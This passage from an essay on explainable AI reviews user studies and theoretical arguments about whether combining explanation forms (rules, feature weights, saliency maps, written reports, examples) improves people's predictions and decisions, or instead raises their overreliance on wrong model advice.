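Maria's four-step explanation contains everything she needs to work out why the model flagged her, but she may learn no more from it than from the rule alone. She might skip the arithmetic, or come to trust the flag more than she should.

### The case for and against combining forms

Each form can fill gaps in the others. In Maria's explanation, for example, the weights show how far she is above the threshold. The loan study *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* found no clear gain in accuracy from any single form and suggests hybrid explanations to make up for each form's shortcomings. It notes that hybrids have helped experts in healthcare but have been little studied with lay people.

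Readers could also use one form of explanation to check another. *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 41 people predicted how similar a model would judge two sentences to be. Some explanations listed the words that mattered most, and others gave analogies, pairs of sentences related in a similar way. A couple of participants said they would like both, to cross-check their assessment. Participants never saw the two together, so the study did not test whether this would work.

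One argument against combining explanations is that reading a second one takes time away from the case itself. Another is that more explanation can persuade people without giving them better reasons. If Maria's flag were a false alarm, a faithful rule, weights and counterfactual would still agree, and she could easily count them as three reasons to believe the flag. If the explanations disagree, she may not know which to trust, or may choose the one that suits her.

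A fair test must compare a combination with each of its parts. If a rule plus feature weights works better than no explanation, the rule alone might have caused the improvement. Tests can measure whether people like an explanation, predict the model's output from it (simulation accuracy), make correct decisions with it (decision accuracy), or accept wrong predictions because of it (overreliance). A combination could improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

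### Predicting the model's output

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the most direct test of simulation accuracy, with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. In each test, a participant saw explanations from LIME, Anchors, a prototype method, a "decision boundary" method that edited the case until the prediction changed, or a composite of all four.

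In the forward test, participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases again with explanations and repeated the predictions without being able to look back. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an altered version of each case, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The researchers balanced the cases so that nobody could succeed by guessing the true answer instead of the model's.

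The table shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points, once people had explanations. The middle columns pool both tests, and the last two pool both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
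| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME's change on the income data (p = 0.014) and the prototypes' change in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032) were statistically significant. The composite included LIME's explanations, yet people who saw it barely improved on the income data. Overload could explain this, but so could chance. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 11-point gap between LIME and the composite has a margin of error of about 14 points, calculated from their published margins. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the composite beat its best component, and it is too small to show that combining explanations did harm.

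Combining explanations can fill a gap only if at least one of them contains the missing information, as one failure shows. The model rated a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive. Changing that word to "teary" and altering two other words made the rating negative. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME gave the changed words tiny weights, which suggested that the rating would stay positive. The decision boundary method offered a different edited sentence that was hard to compare with the new one, and the prototype was a review with no obvious connection. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct.

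### Making better decisions

Predicting a model's output is a different task from using the model to reach a correct answer. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) studied decisions in Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears word by word and players try to answer as early as possible. A computer teammate could show its top ten guesses with scores that roughly indicated its certainty, highlights on the important words in the question, and extracts from the training examples that best matched the question. The software switched each of these on or off at random, giving eight combinations. The analysis covered 30 quiz enthusiasts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices recruited online, who answered 600.

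This design can separate the effect of a combination from the effects of its parts:

extra gain = effect of both − effect of highlights alone − effect of examples alone

The extra gain from combining two forms is calculated in the same way as the 15-point interaction in Maria's score. Highlights and examples together gave enthusiasts an extra gain in accuracy, but gave novices none. For novices, guesses and examples together had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. The pair could still have been better than either form alone. If two forms add 5 points each and together add 7, the extra gain is −3, but the pair beats each form by 2 points. Feng and Boyd-Graber present these effects as coefficients on a chart, not as percentage points, so their practical size is unclear.

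The enthusiasts' extra gain may have come more from the link between the two forms of explanation than from having both. When both were on, the software also highlighted the matching words inside the examples, so players could see at once that, for instance, "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" appeared in both the question and an extract about Thoreau. Three enthusiasts who saw that extract answered correctly before half of the question had appeared, while the earliest correct answer without it came when 72% had appeared.

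In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students, none of them specialist radiologists, to judge whether an AI's finding, such as pneumonia, was present in a chest X-ray. Each person judged 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map showing where the evidence was, 20 with a written explanation describing the evidence in the style of a radiology report, and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

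Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The combination helped when correct advice came with a medically accurate explanation or wrong advice came with an inaccurate one. In these matched cases, accuracy with both forms was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with the map alone. This is the best evidence that a combination can work better than either form alone. In mismatched cases, accuracy with the combination fell by 3.9 points, a borderline result (p = 0.06). But a hospital cannot show explanations only in matched cases, because it would first have to know whether the AI was right.

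The benefit came with slower decisions. People spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation, 39.6 with a map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. They therefore took about 20% longer with both explanations than with neither, but only 0.3 seconds longer than with text alone.

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) asked 70 healthcare workers to improve a diabetes model by changing its training data, for example by removing a feature or excluding extreme values. One group saw a dashboard showing the data's distributions and quality problems. Another saw feature importance and decision rules for the model as a whole. A third group saw both.

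In the hybrid group, 16 of 18 people (89%) raised the model's accuracy, compared with 59% of the data group and 40% of the model group. Those last two percentages fit a data group of 27 and a model group of 25, but the paper lists 25 and 27, so the two groups may be swapped somewhere in the paper. The hybrid group did best either way, and its models were significantly more accurate than those of each other group.

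There are two reasons for caution. First, participants could see the model's accuracy after each change and try again, so they could succeed without understanding why a change had worked. The three groups did not differ significantly on a test of how well they understood the system. Second, the researchers excluded 22 of their 92 recruits for unanswered questions or unfinished tasks, and the hybrid group ended up the smallest. Hybrid users reported a significantly higher workload. If the fuller dashboard made more people give up, those who remained may have been unusually persistent.

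### Rejecting wrong advice

Kayser and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, accuracy with text alone was 7.3 points lower than with text and a map, and 6.2 points lower than with a map alone. When the AI was wrong but the text was relatively accurate, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than when they saw no explanation.

Kayser and colleagues correctly conclude that adding maps reduces the overreliance that text causes, but the combination did only about 1 point better than maps alone. Hospitals that already use written explanations therefore have a reason to add maps, while those that use only maps would gain little protection against wrong advice by adding text.

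Giving people several ways to explore a model doesn't necessarily make them more careful. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an assistant that people could question. The assistant led to better understanding and higher trust, but both groups clearly overrelied on the AI. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. If they are right, Maria could ask sensible questions, get faithful answers and still accept a wrong flag too readily.

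Counter-explanations, which argue against the AI's recommendation, can sometimes help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing them only when a person's trust was high cut overreliance by 10% to 23% and improved final decisions by 8% to 20% in those high-trust moments. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with no counter-explanations. People may stop paying attention to an objection that always appears, which would be a problem for any design that permanently displays a second form of explanation as a safeguard.

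### Liking the explanation

People often like combinations, but their opinions do not reliably predict the other outcomes. Participants in Hase and Bansal's study rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The composite scored 4.47 for film reviews and 5.10 for incomes. These ratings were among the highest in the study, though LIME alone scored slightly higher on both. The composite's effect on simulation accuracy was unclear, and Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people answered more accurately after explanations they had rated highly.

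The clinicians ranked text alone highest of the four options, with an average rank of 1.85, followed by the combination at 2.05, no explanation at 2.98 and the map alone at 3.11. Yet text alone made them most likely to accept wrong advice, and the map they ranked last protected them better against it. They also thought the AI with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all the versions were equally accurate.

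In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way explanations are presented affects satisfaction. Their 20 participants, half of them machine learning experts, used DashAI, a program for building models without writing code. DashAI offered feature importance for the whole model, feature shapes, and SHAP attributions for single cases. Ten participants generated and studied the three explanations one at a time, and ten studied them together. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.38).

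This result is weak evidence about whether order matters, because with ten people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. The list of tasks also ended with a comparison of all three explanations, which would have made the two conditions more alike. All three explanations were feature-based, nobody saw only one of them, and the study did not measure whether people understood the model or made better decisions. It therefore cannot show whether a combination is better than a single form, even for satisfaction. Like the EUCA study, in which 83% of responses approved of self-chosen cards, it measured approval without a comparison.

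### Convincing explanations can mislead

A clinician in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular staff, praised a SHAP chart for showing the expected blood marker as most important: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The match may be reassuring, but it doesn't show that the prediction is right.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, object to judging explanations by their plausibility, which is how convincing people find them. Researchers often measure plausibility by how closely an explanation matches one a human would give. They cite a review in which 68 of 181 studies with a quantitative evaluation used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Jin, Li and Hamarneh call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction misleading, and argue that making every explanation more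 plausible leads people to accept more wrong predictions, because people are more likely to accept a prediction when its explanation is plausible.

They support this argument with two theorems about a person who either accepts the AI's answer or uses their own. It is easiest to follow if the person's own answers are right equally often whether or not the AI is right. The accuracy of the person and AI together is then

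team accuracy = h + a(1 − h)·r − h(1 − a)·w

Here h is the person's own accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy, r is the share of right predictions the person accepts, and w is the share of wrong ones. Accepting a right prediction helps only if the person would have been wrong, and accepting a wrong one does harm only if the person would have been right. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%:

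| Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 77.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 40% | 86% |
| 95% | 70% | 83% |

In the first two rows, the person accepts right and wrong predictions equally often. The first theorem proves that the team can then never be more accurate than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The second theorem gives the conditions for beating both, which require the person to accept right predictions more often than wrong ones. The last two rows show how persuasion can lower the team's accuracy. If adding a second form of explanation raised acceptance of right predictions from 90% to 95% but acceptance of wrong ones from 40% to 70%, people would trust the AI more, but the team's accuracy would fall from 86% to 83%.

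The main objection is that convincing explanations are still useful if the AI is more accurate than the person. The table supports this, because accepting every prediction gives 80% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for accepting three quarters of them at random. Jin, Li and Hamarneh answer that the AI could achieve 80% without the person, and that it is unethical to win trust with explanations that can manipulate people. Their first answer is strong if the person's job is to catch the AI's errors. It is weaker if a person must make the final decision for legal or professional reasons, because the hospital then cannot use the AI alone. Even so, a person who accepts every prediction provides no check on the AI.

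The theorems also assume that a person who rejects the AI's answer falls back on the answer they would have given without it. In practice, an explanation might help that person notice something they had missed and reach a better answer of their own. Jin, Li and Hamarneh acknowledge this simplification.

Their evidence supports the first step of the argument better than the rest. In the earlier data, 35 neurosurgeons gave higher plausibility ratings when they agreed with the AI. The link remained in a new analysis of the same data that adjusted for how easy each scan was, but the data cannot distinguish surgeons who accepted the AI's advice from those who had reached the same answer themselves. In a second analysis, of 16 explanation algorithms, those with higher average plausibility also produced more misleading explanations. This is partly true by definition, because an algorithm whose maps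 are more plausible in every case also produces more plausible maps for wrong predictions.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh still recommend some combinations of explanations, because they can make a bad reason easier to recognise. In their example, a model identifies a bee from the flowers around it. A heatmap over the flowers may confuse people, but adding text that names the flowers makes the model's mistake clear. They also suggest showing the AI's second most likely answer with its own explanation, so that people can compare the two. Both combinations are meant to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, as their second theorem requires.

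### Was it the forms or the amount of information?

None of the experiments that compared combined explanations with their separate parts kept the amount of information constant. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal gave every group the same 16 cases, but the composite group got four explanations for each case. The hybrid dashboard in EXMOS had all five explanation panels that the other two groups saw separately. The combined condition in the clinician study showed the map and the text together.

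This makes both good and bad results hard to interpret. If a combination does better, the reason could be its extra information, which a longer explanation of a single form might also provide. A combination that does worse could be too long, and a shorter one might succeed. An experiment could test these possibilities by giving one group a rule and three weights, a second group the rule alone, and a third group a longer list of weights that takes as long to read as the combination. None of these studies included a group like the third.

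### Why do the results conflict?

Memory could explain some of the differences. In Hase and Bansal's study, the composite's result was 7.4 points above the starting level in the counterfactual test, where people could see the explanation while answering, but 2.1 points below it in the forward test, where they had to remember what they had learned. Rawshan and colleagues similarly found that hiding a decision tree made people less accurate. But the gap between the two tests was larger for prototype explanations alone, so the difficulty is not specific to combinations. The composite's gap could also be due to chance.

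Expertise seems a natural explanation for the Quizbowl results, but Feng and Boyd-Graber cannot separate its effect from those of motivation and competition. The enthusiasts could judge quickly whether an extract was relevant, while the novices may have had too much to read. With the computer's help, novices buzzed about as early as enthusiasts but less accurately, which suggests that they trusted it too much. However, the enthusiasts also competed against each other and could earn a prize by finishing every question, while the novices played alone.

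The kind of expertise probably also matters. Hase and Bansal's students knew enough statistics to read the explanations, but the composite did not clearly help them. The clinicians could compare a map and a description with what they knew about lungs, and the combination helped them when its quality matched that of the advice. Subject knowledge may therefore be more useful for cross-checking than statistical knowledge. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, and neither deliberately varied expertise.

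The order and timing of explanations remain largely untested. Abarca and colleagues' study was too small to rule out an effect on satisfaction. Counter-explanations worked better when people saw them only at moments of high trust. This suggests that timing matters for explanations that challenge the AI, but it isn't evidence that Maria should see her rule before her weights.

Faithfulness cannot explain the whole pattern either. The Quizbowl system used a simple model whose highlights and examples came directly from its calculations, yet novices gained nothing extra from seeing both. In Hase and Bansal's composite, the prototypes came from a second model that shared the original's inner layers but had its own final layer, so a prototype could support a different prediction from the one people were trying to guess. In the X-ray study, the program that wrote the text received the AI's diagnosis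 as part of its input, so it could describe evidence for a finding that was not there. Radiologists rated those explanations for medical accuracy, not for whether they reflected what the AI had computed.

An experiment could test faithfulness directly by changing one part of a combination and keeping the other the same. Some readers would see Maria's correct rule with her correct weights, and others the same rule with weights from the surrogate that doesn't use her BMI. If cross-checking works, the second group should notice that the rule requires a high BMI while the weights assign it no influence, and should trust the explanation less. If they trust it just as much, the weights are making the explanation more persuasive without helping readers check it.
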